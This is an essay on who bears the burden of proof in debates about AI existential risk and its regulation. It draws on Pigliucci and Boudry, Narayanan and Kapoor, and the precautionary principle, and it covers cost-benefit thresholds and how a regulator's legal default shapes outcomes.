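Both sides often say that the other has the burden of proof. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, distinguish two kinds of burden. One of them, the evidential burden, falls on whoever makes the less plausible claim, given what we already know. Someone who says that aliens are visiting the Earth has to prove it, because the distances involved make it so improbable. The burden doesn't automatically fall on whoever makes the "positive" claim, since we can reword almost any positive claim as a negative one. "AI is dangerous", for example, means the same as "AI is not safe". The burden can also move. It was once reasonable to ask climate scientists for more evidence that people were warming the planet, but they have provided it, so the burden is now on anyone who denies it.

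Pigliucci and Boudry would decide what is plausible by asking the relevant experts. This works for flying saucers but not for AI, because the AI experts in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues that people worried about AI have no special burden of proof, because it isn't extraordinary to say that AI could be harmful. That is true, but the claim that AI could kill everyone is much stronger, and the claim that it probably will is stronger still.

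The prudential burden depends on which mistake would be worse, as with the gun that might be loaded. The precautionary principle applies the same idea to new technology. If people suspect that an action is harmful, whoever wants to take it has to show that it isn't. Pigliucci and Boudry warn that the principle can paralyse governments that ignore how likely the harm was to begin with, as in the debate about whether mobile phones cause cancer.

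We can see how the two burdens fit together by asking when a restriction is worth its cost. Suppose it costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk of a loss L. If p is the probability of the loss, the restriction is worth having when

p > C / (f × L)

If the loss would be 1,000 times the cost of the restriction, and the restriction removes half the risk, then p has to be above 0.2% for the restriction to be worth its cost. A greater loss lowers this threshold, but we still need some reason to think that p exceeds it. The restriction might also leave the risk unchanged or increase it, in which case f would be zero or negative.

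In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want to restrict AI. They think that a state shouldn't limit anyone's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it would have to explain to the people and businesses who lost a great deal why a speculative danger justified the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor call the burden "asymmetric" because people use high estimates, but not low ones, to argue for restrictions. Low estimates would also need a defence if somebody used them that way. Cowen similarly thinks that worried people need a more convincing case, according to the episode summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, and that they are too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is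 "far from certain". But a risk can be far from certain and still justify a restriction. Speed limits, for example, apply to every driver even though most trips wouldn't end in a crash without them.

The usual reply is that the people AI might harm haven't agreed to the danger either. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that it is safe to build systems more intelligent than we are. Existing laws don't settle who is right, since a drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, but a publisher doesn't have to show that a new book is harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect treat AI more like a book, while supporters of the precautionary principle treat it more like a drug. To choose between these approaches, we have to ask how much harm AI could do and whether we could undo it, which are the same questions the burden of proof was supposed to settle.

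Several readers of AI as Normal Technology objected that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be so sure if nobody can estimate the risk. The same reader agreed that governments should choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, but thought those policies should also do good if the risk is high. The second condition is much harder to meet. Better cyber-security easily meets the first, but might do little if AI was likely to escape human control. Another reader pointed out that stopping AI could have enormous downsides too.

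The precautionary principle has a similar problem, because it usually treats leaving things as they are as the safe choice. Cowen denies that we have such a choice, because he says the calm of recent decades is ending anyway. If AI could help prevent a pandemic or a war, people might suspect a ban of being harmful too. Its supporters would then have to show that the ban was safe, and they couldn't do that any more than the companies could.

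### Is declining to estimate neutral?

A philosopher can decline to estimate the risk or take a side, but a regulator will find that harder. Suppose a drug regulator won't say how likely a new drug is to cause heart failure. People will take the drug if the law lets companies sell it until the regulator bans it, but not if companies need approval first. The regulator is equally ignorant in both cases, and the legal default decides what happens. Similarly, if companies may build more powerful AI unless a government stops them, a government that won't estimate the risk is letting them go ahead. It can't use its ignorance to justify this, because an equally ignorant government would be stopping them if they needed approval first.

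Hindustan Times reports that a body that writes standard insurance policies has produced a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims, and that several big insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude such risks. Insurers say they lack the evidence to price these risks, which is probably true. But the damage can happen whether or not insurers can price it, and if it does, customers will pay for it.

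A reader of AI as Normal Technology went further and said that any choice of priorities reflects a decision about likelihood, however uncertain you say you are. This is a little too strong. A government may reject a restriction because it doubts the restriction would work or objects to it on principle. Refusing to estimate a risk doesn't necessarily mean believing the risk is low, though it can have the same results.

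This is a reason to consider the consequences of doing nothing as carefully as those of acting. MacGillivray (2019) describes risk regulation in these terms and argues that people should apply their values openly when deciding what to do, not informally when assessing the evidence. An official who exaggerates a danger because caution seems wise is hiding a value judgement in the assessment, and so is one who gives no estimate because regulation seems unwise.

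Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn write in *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support* that we can't wait until scientists know the probabilities, and that decision-makers often have good reason to act without them. One of their examples is the long-term trend in extreme weather in a particular region. A coastal town rebuilding its sea wall may not be able to get a reliable probability for the worst flood of the next fifty years, but it still has to decide how high to build it. It can also make the foundations strong enough to support a higher wall later, in case the sea rises faster than expected.

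Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar for AI when they ask governments to become more responsive to new evidence. This works well for dangers that give some warning. But they acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.
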